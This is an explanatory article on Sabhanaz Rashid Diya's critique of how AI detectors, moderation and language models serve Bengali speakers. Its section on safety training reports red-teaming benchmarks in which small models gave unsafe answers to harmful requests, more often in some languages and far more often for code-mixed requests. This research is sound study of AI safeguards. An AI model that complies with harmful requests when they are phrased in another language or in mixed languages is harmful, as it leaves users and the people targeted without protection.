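# Sabhanaz Rashid Diya on language inequity in AI and large language models

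## Who is Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, and what does Diya say about language and AI?

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya is a technology policy specialist who founded and runs the Tech Global Institute, a nonprofit that works on how technology companies and governments treat people in the Global South (lower- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America). She previously headed public policy for Bangladesh at Meta, which owns Facebook. Diya argues that artificial intelligence (AI) tools, and social media platforms' safeguards against their misuse, work worse for people outside the English-speaking West.

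Part of the reason is language. AI systems that handle text and speech learn from examples, most of which are in English. They tend to make more mistakes in Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The citizen-media network Global Voices, in *Lost in translation* (2026), made this complaint about commercial AI products in general. Diya came to it from a more specific problem, misleading political posts in Bangladesh and the tools that journalists and platforms use to catch them.

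### From Facebook to the Tech Global Institute

Facebook, now Meta, made Diya its public policy manager for Bangladesh in 2020. Its regional headquarters in Singapore announced the appointment at an online meeting with Mustafa Jabbar, the minister for posts and telecommunications. According to The Daily Star's *Facebook appoints Sabhanaz Rashid as public policy manager of Bangladesh*, ministry sources quoted Facebook officials as saying that Diya, a Bengali speaker, would be able to respond quickly to Bangladesh-related issues. This secondhand remark suggests that Facebook thought her Bengali was worth mentioning to the minister.

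Diya led Meta's teams for government relations, content governance, privacy and transparency, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute also lists her as a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum describes her in its speaker profile as a computational social scientist, and includes hate speech, online harms and AI among the matters she handled at Meta. Before joining Meta, she worked at the Gates Foundation, the US aid agency USAID and the World Bank. Her career has been mostly in policy, and her published arguments are also about policy. She knows from the inside how a platform deals with a country like Bangladesh, though her public remarks on AI and language cite no internal Meta figures.

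The Tech Global Institute works on platform accountability, "responsible and inclusive" AI and internet governance. In July 2024 it joined the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups. By then it had a network of more than 90 experts in 26 cities. These details come from the alliance's announcement, *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024).

Some of the institute's work is forensic. Before Bangladesh's general election of January 2024, a video on Facebook appeared to show Tarique Rahman, the exiled leader of the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party, suggesting that the party "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid annoying the United States. The institute and Witness, a nonprofit that helps people use video and other technology to defend human rights, concluded that the video was probably a deepfake. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has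 made or altered with AI and passed off as real. Benjamin Parkin of the Financial Times reported the case in *Deepfakes for $24 a month* (2023). A party official complained to him that when the party asked Meta to remove such material, "most of the time they don't bother to reply". Meta removed the Rahman video after the newspaper contacted the company.

The institute also studies ordinary political activity on Facebook, which more than half of Bangladesh's social media users visit each month. Just before the election, it published a study of how the two main parties reached millions of people there, which Global Voices described in *Bangladesh* (2024). A later study examined coordinated networks that spread disinformation about women during the same campaign, as Faiaz reported in *Disinformation campaigns target women and minorities in Bangladesh* (2025). Neither study is about AI and language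 as such, but they show what the institute mostly works on.

### Why Bengali counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. Labelled data means examples that a person has tagged with the right answer, such as Facebook posts marked as hate speech or harmless. Bengali has about 242 million speakers but is still low-resource because, according to the Indian news site BehanBox, there is not enough Bengali online for developers to collect.

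Developers can use what a language's speakers write only if it is in digital form and somewhere they can reach it. Someone must first transcribe conversations and scan printed books. The International Telecommunication Union put internet use in Bangladesh at only 44.5 percent of the population in 2023, which probably explains part of the shortage of data.

*Mind the Language Gap*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, points out that the text available in languages with little training data is also often of poor quality and does not represent the language or the society that speaks it. For example, a developer might collect a fair amount of Bengali text and find little in it that reflects how people in Dhaka argue about politics.

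The label covers a wide range, and Bengali is far from the worst case. Some researchers rate it "low-to-moderate", and it has its own language models. *BanglaLlama* (2026) presents a family of five, for which the developers assembled 224,000 training examples of instructions with suitable responses. They produced the examples by translation, which suggests how little ready-made material they had. Bangladesh also has around 40 minority languages, 14 of them endangered, and many have hardly any written text. BehanBox counts more than 650 languages across South Asia, most of which have no computing resources. If Diya is right about Bengali, speakers of these languages are presumably even worse off.

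### How language models and detectors learn

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The training software breaks the text into short pieces, and the model predicts which piece comes next. The software compares the prediction with the actual next piece, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more likely next time. It repeats this billions of times or more. Patterns that are rare in the text lead to far fewer corrections than common ones. If only a small share of the text is in Bengali, the model gets little practice in it, although some of what it learns from English carries over.

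A detector takes a clip, a picture or a passage of text and scores how likely it is that AI made it. Developers train it on two sets of examples, one genuine and one AI-made, and adjust it until its scores separate the two well. They then choose a cut-off above which the tool flags an item. If nearly all the genuine voices in the training set were American, the detector has not been trained on genuine Bengali speakers recorded on cheap phones, and its score for such a recording may be little better than a guess.

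The detector can then make two kinds of error. A false positive is a genuine or harmless item that it wrongly flags, and a false negative is a fake or harmful item that it misses. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Adjusting the cut-off therefore only trades one error for the other, whereas better examples reduce both.

False positives do the most damage where real deepfakes are scarce, as they seem to have been in Bangladesh. In her op-ed *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms in the Global South* (2024), Diya wrote that deepfakes made up under 2 percent of the false and misleading information around the 2024 election, while cheapfakes made up nearly half. Cheapfakes are media manipulated without AI, through basic editing or a false caption.

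If AI made 20 of 1,000 misleading clips, a detector that catches 90 percent of AI clips and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 18 of the AI clips and 98 of the other 980. (The error rates are invented.) A fact-checker who trusted it would report 116 deepfakes, nearly six times the true number. If the rate of wrong flags doubled to 20 percent because the clips were in Bengali, the count would rise to 214, and more than nine in ten would be mistakes.

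### What Diya claims

Diya has not set out her position in one place. This section summarizes it as five claims, drawn from the op-ed, Parkin's article and WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024).

- Developers did not train detectors on the right range of examples. Diya told WIRED in September 2024 that there are many false positives "because they weren't trained on certain data".
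- Detectors err more often outside English. In December 2023 Parkin reported her view that off-the-shelf products were particularly ineffective on content in other languages. In February 2024 Diya wrote that detection was unlikely to be equitable across the "global majority", her other term for the Global South, because of historic lags with context and language cues. In September 2024 she added that tools for spotting AI-written text tend to flag English by non-native speakers.
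- Platforms write their rules and labels with Western users in mind. She called their proposed solutions "very western-centric" in December 2023. In February 2024 she objected that warning labels were mostly in English and that rules about deepfakes let cheapfakes through.
- Wrong counts could lead to bad laws. This is a September 2024 point: false positives inflate the apparent number of deepfakes, and legislators may then crack down on a problem that is largely imaginary.
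- Money goes to the wrong places. Also in September 2024, she said that funding was flowing into detection when it should go to news outlets and civil society organisations that people can trust.

The best-known version of the first claim comes from Sam Gregory, the program director of Witness, rather than from Diya. He told WIRED that developers had prioritised US-accented English and the faces most common in the Western world, and the magazine concluded that the tools rely mostly on Western data. Diya's phrase "certain data" is vaguer but suggests a similar point.

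Diya's worry that detection already takes too many resources is also in some tension with her view that detectors fail for lack of Bengali examples, which might suggest spending more on such examples. Her interview with Parkin helps explain the worry. She argued that the greater threat was that politicians would use the mere possibility of deepfakes to dismiss true and awkward information. An Indian politician had already done this with leaked audio in which he allegedly discussed corruption in his party. He called it fake, but fact-checkers rejected his claim. Better software would help a little in such a case, but the public would still have to believe whoever reported the result, and a tool that often flagged genuine recordings as fake would lend support to the politician's denial.

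In Parkin's article, Diya also makes an argument unrelated to software. Large platforms had responded to AI fakes mainly with rules for political advertising. Diya thought those rules would have limited effect in Bangladesh, where advertisements are a smaller part of political communication. Even a perfect Bengali translation of the rules would not solve that problem.

The Tech Global Institute has since raised broader concerns in recommendations to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarises them in *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance concerns*. The summary lists among the institute's concerns the exclusion of low-resource languages from "dominant AI systems" and many countries' use of imported AI without any local capacity to audit it. The institute's proposals include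 support for multilingual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for scoring and comparing AI systems. The summary is undated, but CADE wrote it before the dialogue met. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the meeting dates as 6 and 7 July 2026, so the Tech Global Institute probably sent its recommendations in the first half of that year.

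### How much of the record concerns language models

| Date | Text or interview | Whose words | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Financial Times article by Parkin | Diya, in quotation and paraphrase | Detectors, platform rules, false claims of fakery |
| January 2024 | Study of Facebook in Bangladesh's election, described by Global Voices | The institute | Political parties on Facebook |
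| February 2024 | Op-ed by Diya | Diya | Cheapfakes, platform rules, labels, detection |
| September 2024 | WIRED article | Diya, in quotation and paraphrase | Detectors, delays, funding |
| May 2025 (date of press report) | Study of gendered disinformation, described by Faiaz | The institute | Abuse and disinformation on Facebook |
| 2026, before July | Submission to the UN dialogue, summarised by CADE | The institute | AI governance, including low-resource languages |

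Almost all of this concerns detection and content moderation (a platform's decisions, by software or people, to remove, label or limit what users post). Diya's own words in the op-ed and the two articles deal with fakes, tools for spotting them and rules for handling them. Language models come up indirectly, when she talks to WIRED about detectors of AI-written text. Even there, she describes a fault in the detector, and the person harmed is writing in English.

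The Daily Star's *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya*, an index of her articles there from 2015 to September 2025, lists pieces on surveillance, data protection and the satellite internet service Starlink, but no title about AI and language. The closest in theme is a January 2024 column that criticizes Bangladesh's draft data protection law for copying existing frameworks and missing local nuances.

The UN submission is therefore the only text in the table that plausibly covers language models, though the phrase "dominant AI systems" could also cover much else. The complaint is the institute's, and CADE's summary gives no figures for Bengali or any other language. Diya's three texts contain nothing about how well a chatbot answers questions in Bengali, so those measurements have to come from other researchers.

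## Why do detection and moderation tools fail more often outside English?

In her September 2024 interview with WIRED, Diya linked narrow training data to false positives, especially on English by non-native speakers. She linked those false positives to inflated counts and misguided laws. She also said that tools for making synthetic media are far easier to get than tools for detecting it. When an item had to be sent to better-equipped specialists elsewhere, she said, it took "at least a few weeks" before anyone could confidently call it AI-generated, and by then the damage was done.

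The complaint about delay holds even if the specialists are always right, because a fake released three days before an election has already had its effect by the time they reply. The prediction about legislators is harder to assess, because Diya gave WIRED no example of a law based on an inflated count. The claim about non-native English is the easiest to test, and several research groups have tested it.

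Most of the evidence for audio and video is testimony. Sam Gregory of Witness told WIRED that most tools on the market offer a confidence rate of only 85 to 90 percent. The magazine added that the rate "plummets" for material from places like Bangladesh or Senegal, but gave no lower figure. A tool's confidence rate also doesn't measure how often it is right.

Gregory and Richard Ngamita, founder of Thraets, a nonprofit that studies digital threats in Africa, pointed to media quality, a cause that has little to do with language. Gregory said that developers trained many early deepfake detectors on high-quality media, and that background noise or compression by social media apps can produce a wrong result. Ngamita said that the cheap phones common in much of the world take poorer pictures and video, which causes more detection errors.

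Ngamita also said that local groups can't easily build their own detectors, because most of the African data is on paper and his team lacks the computing power to run the models it has in mind. His team sends suspicious items to a European university instead. Gregory's colleague shirin anlen wrote in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025) that even the most advanced tools were failing journalists and human rights defenders where they needed them most. Witness staff see many failures because they run a rapid response service for suspected fakes, but their cases are probably unusually hard, since people have less reason to ask for help with an obvious fake.

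### How a weak detector inflates the count

A larger version of the earlier illustration shows how much a count of fakes can depend on the detector. Suppose, using invented figures, that fact-checkers run 10,000 misleading items through a detector. AI made 200 of them, and the detector catches 90 percent of those.

| | 10 percent false positives | 30 percent false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items flagged | 180 | 180 |
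| Other items flagged | 980 | 2,940 |
| Total flagged | 1,160 | 3,120 |
| Share of flagged items that AI made | about 16 percent | about 6 percent |
| Apparent share of AI fakes (true share: 2 percent) | about 12 percent | about 31 percent |

If *p* is the true share of AI fakes, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the apparent share is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is small, this is not much more than *f*. Even with no AI fakes, the detector in the middle column would give an apparent share of 10 percent. Two countries with equally few fakes could therefore have very different apparent shares only because the detector is less accurate on one country's language or phones.

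Someone who knows the error rates can correct for the inflation. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (apparent share − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), which returns 2 percent in both columns. To estimate *f* for Bengali, researchers could run the detector on a few hundred clips that they know AI did not make, which is much less work than building a new detector. When *f* is high, though, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the result. In the right-hand column, a researcher who put the false positive rate at 28 percent instead of 30 would conclude that about 5 percent of the items were AI fakes.

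Such a test should include cheapfakes. WIRED noted that faulty models or untrained researchers can mistake these for AI-generated content. A detector that does well on unedited recordings might therefore do much worse on the edited material that fact-checkers handle.

### Cheapfakes in Bangladesh's elections

In her February 2024 op-ed, Diya gave no source for the figures of nearly half for cheapfakes and under 2 percent for deepfakes. They probably came from a study with closely matching figures that the Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation FactWatch (2024) published on 4 February. The researchers gathered 200 reports by four fact-checking organisations from the eight weeks before the election and reduced them to 157 separate items. Three of these (1.9 percent) were deepfake videos. Altered videos or images made up 43.9 percent of the techniques.

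The "nearly half" figure may be too low by Diya's own definition of cheapfakes. Her op-ed includes audio insertion and recontextualisation as cheapfake methods, but FactWatch listed manipulated soundtracks (3.6 percent) and out-of-context material (18 percent) separately. Adding them brings the total to about 65 percent.

The deepfake figure is weak in a different way because it covers only what professional fact-checkers chose to debunk. They passed over some fake recordings of phone calls because few people shared them. The main opposition party also boycotted the election, which FactWatch thought gave people less reason to invest in disinformation. But the figure counts fact-checkers' published findings, not everything an automated detector flagged. The inflation that Diya warned about in September does not seem to have affected the figures she used in February.

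Diya objected in the op-ed that platforms had written their rules for deepfakes, the rarer problem. Meta's policy on manipulated media applied only to deepfakes. TikTok's also depended on whether AI had made the item, while YouTube removed doctored content if it risked "egregious harm". Platforms argued that their other policies covered cheapfakes, but Diya thought this led to arbitrary enforcement. She wrote that existing approaches relied too much on technical standards and spoken words, and overlooked facial cues and graphics laid over a picture. She also doubted that labels, which were mostly in English, would calm anyone already inclined to believe a fake.

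Meta has since changed the rule she criticised. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews selected moderation decisions and can overrule the company, had called for a broader policy in a case about an edited clip of President Joe Biden. In April 2024 Meta announced that it would label a wider range of video, audio and images, and would consider a more prominent label for any "digitally created or altered" media that carried a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. That wording covers ordinary editing as well as AI, which answers much of Diya's objection to the rule's scope, but it does not help Meta detect a doctored clip in Bengali.

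AI fakes were much more common by Bangladesh's next general election, in February 2026. In *2026 election misinformation trends*, an analysis for the fact-checking group Dismislab, Raso (2026) examined 528 false or misleading election claims that nine organisations had debunked. Most still involved no AI, but about 12 percent had been generated or manipulated with it, roughly six times the 2024 share. The two studies drew on different fact-checkers and sorted items differently, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the increase is surely real.

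The most common format, at 54.5 percent of the cases, was the "photocard", a picture with a headline or quotation laid out to look like a news outlet's own graphic. One forged card showed the leader of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami threatening to send Hindus to India if they did not vote for the party. To debunk a card like this, someone has to read the Bengali and check whether the outlet published it, and knowing whether AI made the card helps little.

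It may also be hard to tell whether an item was made with AI. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) described a set of 72 AI-manipulated items, 28 percent of which were AI-edited photocards that attributed false quotes to politicians. Someone could make the same card with a basic image editor. Meta's old policy on manipulated media covered neither version, since it applied only to videos in which AI made people appear to say things they had not said.

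### Do text detectors penalise non-native English?

The best-known evidence for Diya's remark about non-native writers comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and 5 percent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

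Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. AI-written text tends to score low, so many detectors treat a low score as a sign of AI. Text by someone writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary is also fairly predictable, so these detectors can mistake it for AI-written text.

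To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays more native-sounding vocabulary. The rate of wrong flags fell to 12 percent, even though ChatGPT had edited the essays. In the reverse test, ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, and the rate rose to 57 percent. This result is less convincing because an AI had in fact rewritten the flagged text.

This explanation differs slightly from Diya's. She blamed missing training data, but a detector that only checks perplexity against a cut-off does not learn from labelled human essays, so adding essays from Dhaka to a training set would not help it.

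The size of the gap was also in doubt, partly because the two groups of writers differed in age, topic and purpose as well as in native language. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that it found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. TOEFL essays are often about that long.

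In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. Plagramme did much better than the detectors of 2023, but all its mistakes were still in the TOEFL group. Its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must have caused the remaining gap.

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three popular detectors on 72 journal abstracts published before ChatGPT. He classed authors as native or non-native English speakers by the country of their institution, which is a rough guide. Results differed more between tools than between the two groups of authors, and one tool made more mistakes on abstracts by native speakers.

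| Study | Detector and text | Wrongly flagged, non-native | Wrongly flagged, native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Average of seven, English essays | 61.2 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme, the same English essays | 23.1 percent | 0 percent |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme, Czech essays by learners and native schoolchildren | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Pratama | GPTZero, English abstracts | 0 percent | 0 percent |
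| Pratama | ZeroGPT, English abstracts | 13.9 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Pratama | DetectGPT, English abstracts | 36.1 percent | 27.8 percent |

GPTZero had a perfect record until Pratama had AI models polish the abstracts for readability. It then rated 25 percent of the non-native authors' abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11 percent of the native authors'. People writing in a second language have the most reason to use such help, so this may now be the more important form of the bias.

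The Czech results complicate the perplexity theory. Learners' essays were less predictable than native children's, apparently because mistakes in Czech's elaborate word endings surprise a language model. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against learners across three kinds of detector, but they found strong support for Diya's general point about training data. A simple detector they trained mostly on newspapers and magazines wrongly flagged 1 percent of similar writing but 80 percent of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. Another detector seemed to favour native children until the researchers noticed that those children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. Replacing them with ordinary spaces cut the detector's accuracy on the children's work from 72 to 42 percent.

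*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) is by far the largest test. It used 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and as corrected by a native-speaking editor. The data came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The four that relied on simple word statistics flagged nearly every document both before and after correction, which made them useless rather than biased. Editing reduced the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 17 to 8 percent but raised that of another, LastDE+, from 20 to 27 percent. The study had no group of native writers, so it could not measure the size of any gap between native and non-native writers.

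*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays that university applicants submitted before ChatGPT. The rates rose when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use, and GPTZero's rose tenfold when the researchers also relaxed the confidence threshold.

Diya's statement that "any of the off the shelf tools" tend to make this mistake was therefore too broad. Some detectors rarely flag unaided human writing, whoever wrote it. Others are still too inaccurate to give a reliable count, and a journalist choosing among free tools can't easily tell which is which. None of these studies tested text in Bengali, so they don't show how well any detector would work on a Bengali news post.

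### Moderation in Bengali and similar languages

Unlike an AI detector, moderation software has to determine whether a post breaks a rule, no matter who or what wrote it, so it has to interpret the post's meaning. Language matters even for video, because companies rely heavily on captions, transcripts and subtitles to moderate it.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on harmful-content detection or language tools, mainly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Some had worked at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI. The interviews did not cover Bengali, but the experts explained in detail how the errors arise.

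Some failures begin before anyone trains a model. Industry staff told the researchers that they could easily get users' posts inside their companies, while academics said their access had become more restricted in recent years. Large platforms, then, are mostly short of labelled posts rather than posts in general. Labelling requires people who know the language, but one company had assigned Kenyan moderators to Swahili dialects they did not understand. A former employee of a social media company recalled that it had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring.

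Software has to work out what language a post is in. It often gets this wrong with code-mixing, where people use two languages in one sentence, often spelling one in the other's alphabet. It may mistake Tamil written in Latin letters for English, or confuse a Tamil-English mix with a Kannada-English one. A misidentified post may go to the wrong model or reviewer.

The next step cuts words into pieces and often reduces them to a root. Common methods choose the pieces by how frequently they occur, which works well for English. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua build long words from many meaningful parts, and frequency-based methods may cut these in the wrong places. A Tamil researcher gave the example of *amma* (mother) and *ama* (yes). People stretch both to *aammaa* online, the first in insults and the second to show enthusiasm, and software that standardizes spelling can confuse them and miss the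 insult.

Models can also learn the wrong associations. An industry practitioner said that "Allahu Akbar" appears in Western media mostly in reports of terrorism, so a model trained on that coverage may treat an everyday expression of joy or grief as suspicious. Speakers of the same language can face both false positives like this one and false negatives like the missed Tamil insult, so they lose harmless posts while abuse stays up.

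Several of these problems probably apply to Bengali. Many Bengali speakers type in Latin letters and mix in English. The language is spoken in Bangladesh and by more than 106 million people in India, and vocabulary, dialect and religious politics differ between the two countries. A reviewer from Kolkata might miss a slur from Chittagong or misread a harmless phrase. Arabic also spans very different societies, and Meta's difficulties with it are better documented. Meta's moderation of Bengali has improved since 2020, though concerns about its accuracy remain.

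Interviews like these are good evidence of how errors happen, but not of how often they happen. The interviewees worked on the problem professionally and had reason to want more investment in it. But they included people from inside the companies, and their technical examples are specific enough for others to check. Several also thought that more data alone would not be enough, because methods designed around English would still cut words badly. Diya's phrase about "certain data" does not cover this problem with the methods.

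### The Oversight Board's decisions

Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, offers apparent counterevidence. He analysed 147 Oversight Board decisions from 2020 to 2025. Among fully reviewed cases with a clear ruling, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64 percent of English-language cases and 73 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

Only 72 cases entered that comparison. The published percentages fit 25 of 39 English cases and 24 of 33 others, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of roughly −13 to +30 percentage points. That range does not rule out a substantial disadvantage for non-English speakers. The language labels are also uncertain. The Board's records did not state the language in 75 of the 147 cases, and Chala counted all of these as English in his main analysis, although many came from countries where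 English is not the main language. The result held when he coded them in other ways.

Even a much larger sample would not measure everyday moderation, because the Board takes up only a small share of the cases that users appeal or Meta refers to it, and users' appeals come disproportionately from North America and Europe. South Asia accounted for 12 of the 147 cases. Suppose Meta wrongly removed one in 100 English posts and five in 100 Bengali ones. If the Board picked the most disputed removals in each language, it might well overturn about 70 percent of both. The equal rates would mean that the Board was even-handed with the cases it chose, but Meta would still have wrongly removed Bengali posts at five times the rate of English ones.

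Chala did find a difference in procedure. About 49 percent of English-language cases ended in a summary decision, compared with 28 percent of cases in other languages. In a summary decision, Meta typically reverses itself once the Board asks about a post. Meta's staff may recognise mistakes more readily in English, or the Board may deliberately choose non-English cases that raise harder questions. The records don't show which explanation is right. To compare everyday error rates, fluent speakers would have to recheck a random sample of Meta's decisions in each language.

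## How much worse do language models serve Bengali speakers, and why?

No text by Diya or the Tech Global Institute on how well language models work in Bengali has turned up. Her diagnosis of detectors largely applies to language models too, because they are trained on very little Bengali. Two other causes have less to do with the amount of training data. The software that splits text into pieces often handles Bengali script inefficiently, and companies do most of their safety work in English.

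### How little Bengali the models see

*Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4* (Das, Ahmed and Guha, 2025) puts the number of Bengali speakers at over 284 million, about 3.5 percent of the world's population. Bengali's share of training text is much smaller. The lower figure of 242 million speakers probably leaves out people who speak Bengali as a second language.

Meta's Llama 3 model, released in 2024, gives a rough idea of the difference. According to the trade publication New Digital Age, only 5 percent of its training text was in languages other than English, and that text covered just 30 languages. If Meta had divided it equally, each language would have had about 0.17 percent of the training text, or one word for every 570 or so in English. For Bengali, that is one-twentieth of its speakers' share of the world's population. The real division was surely unequal, and Bengali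 probably got less than German or Spanish.

Developers can collect a fair amount of Bengali text. For *TituLLMs*, Nahin, Nandi and colleagues (2025) gathered about 37 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to train two Bengali models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so 37 billion tokens would suit a model with roughly 2 billion parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions. By this rule, a Bengali model of that size would need far more Bengali text than Nahin and colleagues gathered, or a great deal of text in other languages.

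Language models can transfer some kinds of knowledge between languages quite well. A model that has learned from English text how an electrical transformer changes voltage can often explain it in Bengali. But it can't learn from English text what English speakers rarely write about, such as village politics in Noakhali or the words people there use for everyday things.

### How tokenisation makes Bengali longer

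Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. Developers build these tokenisers by running a program over a large sample of text. The program joins the most common pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token and repeats this until it has a set number of tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while Bengali words may stay in fragments because they rarely appear in the sample.

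Bengali also starts at a disadvantage because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Bengali letter or vowel sign. "I eat rice" takes 10 bytes, including the spaces. The Bengali equivalent, আমি ভাত খাই, has nearly the same number of characters but takes 29 bytes.

| How the tokeniser splits the sentence | I eat rice | আমি ভাত খাই |
|---|---|---|
| Into words | 3 tokens (I, eat, rice) | 3 tokens (আমি, ভাত, খাই) |
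| Into characters, counting spaces | 10 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Into bytes | 10 tokens | 29 tokens |

These splits are illustrations and may not match any particular product. A tokeniser built on English would keep the three English words whole but might break the Bengali into characters, making it nearly four times as long in tokens. If it split the Bengali into bytes instead, the Bengali would be almost ten times as long. A tokeniser built on plenty of Bengali could make the two sentences nearly equal in length.

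Longer sequences take more computation to process, and less text fits within the maximum length that a model can read. They may also make the text harder to learn from, since the model has to combine several fragments to get the meaning that an English word gives in one piece. Bhowmik, Dipto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities for Bengali*, tested ten open-source models and found that accuracy tended to be lower where the tokeniser split the text into more pieces. This doesn't prove that the splitting caused the errors, because a developer who used little Bengali to build the tokeniser probably also used little to train the model.

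Tokenisation is the easier of the two problems to fix. Nahin and colleagues added Bengali tokens to an existing Llama tokeniser, and newer multilingual models generally have better tokenisers.

### Safety training in English

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Testers then try to make it misbehave, and the developer may add filters for whatever still gets through. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues observed in *Soteria* (2025) that this testing and filtering remained centred on English even as tokenisers improved. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English often refuses it in another language too, but it may not do so reliably.

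To measure the difference, they built XThreatBench, a set of 3,000 harmful requests in 12 languages, with 250 in each. The requests fall into ten categories, such as fraud, hate speech and political manipulation. The researchers gave them to four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each response was unsafe. They also used MultiJail, an older set of harmful English requests that translators had put into Bengali and other languages. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe response before the researchers changed the models.

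| Model | XThreatBench, Bengali | XThreatBench, English | MultiJail, Bengali | MultiJail, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 28 | 21 | 34 | 43 |
| Qwen 2 (7 billion) | 13 | 14 | 14 | 35 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) | 25 | 16 | 20 | 35 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 14 | 7 | 16 | 21 |

On XThreatBench, three of the four models were less safe in Bengali. With 250 requests per language, the margin of error on each difference is between five and eight percentage points. The gaps for Mistral and Phi are probably real, and Llama's is borderline.

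But on MultiJail all four models were safer in Bengali, Qwen by 21 points. The XThreatBench figures alone would suggest that Bengali speakers get less protection, so the conclusion depends on which benchmark is quoted.

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that low-resource languages were the most vulnerable group. Their own figures don't consistently support this, even on XThreatBench, where Mistral gave unsafe responses to 5 percent of the requests in Telugu, a south Indian language, compared with 16 percent in English. This may be because a small model writes Telugu too badly to produce anything harmful in it. If so, a low rate partly reflects weak language ability, and it could rise as models get better at the language unless their safety training improves too. The judge may also have missed some harmful responses in languages it handles less well.

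These are small models from 2024, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to the large commercial chatbots of 2026. The evidence that code-mixing weakens safeguards is more dramatic, though it doesn't cover Bengali. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reported that unsafe responses rose from about 9 percent for English requests to about 69 percent for code-mixed versions, and above 90 percent in some Hindi and Arabic cases. Bengali speakers also mix in English, so a similar weakness is plausible.

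The same paper reported that when researchers edited a fact inside a model in English, the change often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. If a developer corrected a false claim about a Bangladeshi election only in English, the model might therefore still repeat it to people who ask in Bengali.

### General and local knowledge

Each new generation of English-oriented models has done better in low-resource languages than the last. The improvement is clearest on questions like those in school and university exams, because the facts are the same in any language and English text covers them well. In 2025, Bhowmik and colleagues still found that Bengali scores trailed English ones, particularly among smaller models. The largest commercial models have probably closed much of that gap on translated exam questions.

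A high score on a translated exam doesn't fully show how well a model serves Bengali speakers, because the questions were usually written for people elsewhere. A model could do well on questions about American law and European history while knowing little about Bangladeshi land records. In *From Facts to Folklore*, Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues tested multilingual models with questions on folk traditions, cooking and regional dialects. The models did well in the non-cultural categories but struggled with the cultural ones. Translating more English text would not help much, because the missing knowledge was never in it.

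Smaller models also have trouble reasoning in Bengali. A comparison in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Bangla Language Processing (BLP-2025)* (2025) gave small models the relevant reasoning steps with each question. The steps helped on the harder questions, but the models did not make effective use of those written in Bengali. For people who rely on a small model because it runs cheaply on local equipment, the gap may therefore be wider than the leading chatbots' scores suggest.

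### Nine dialects

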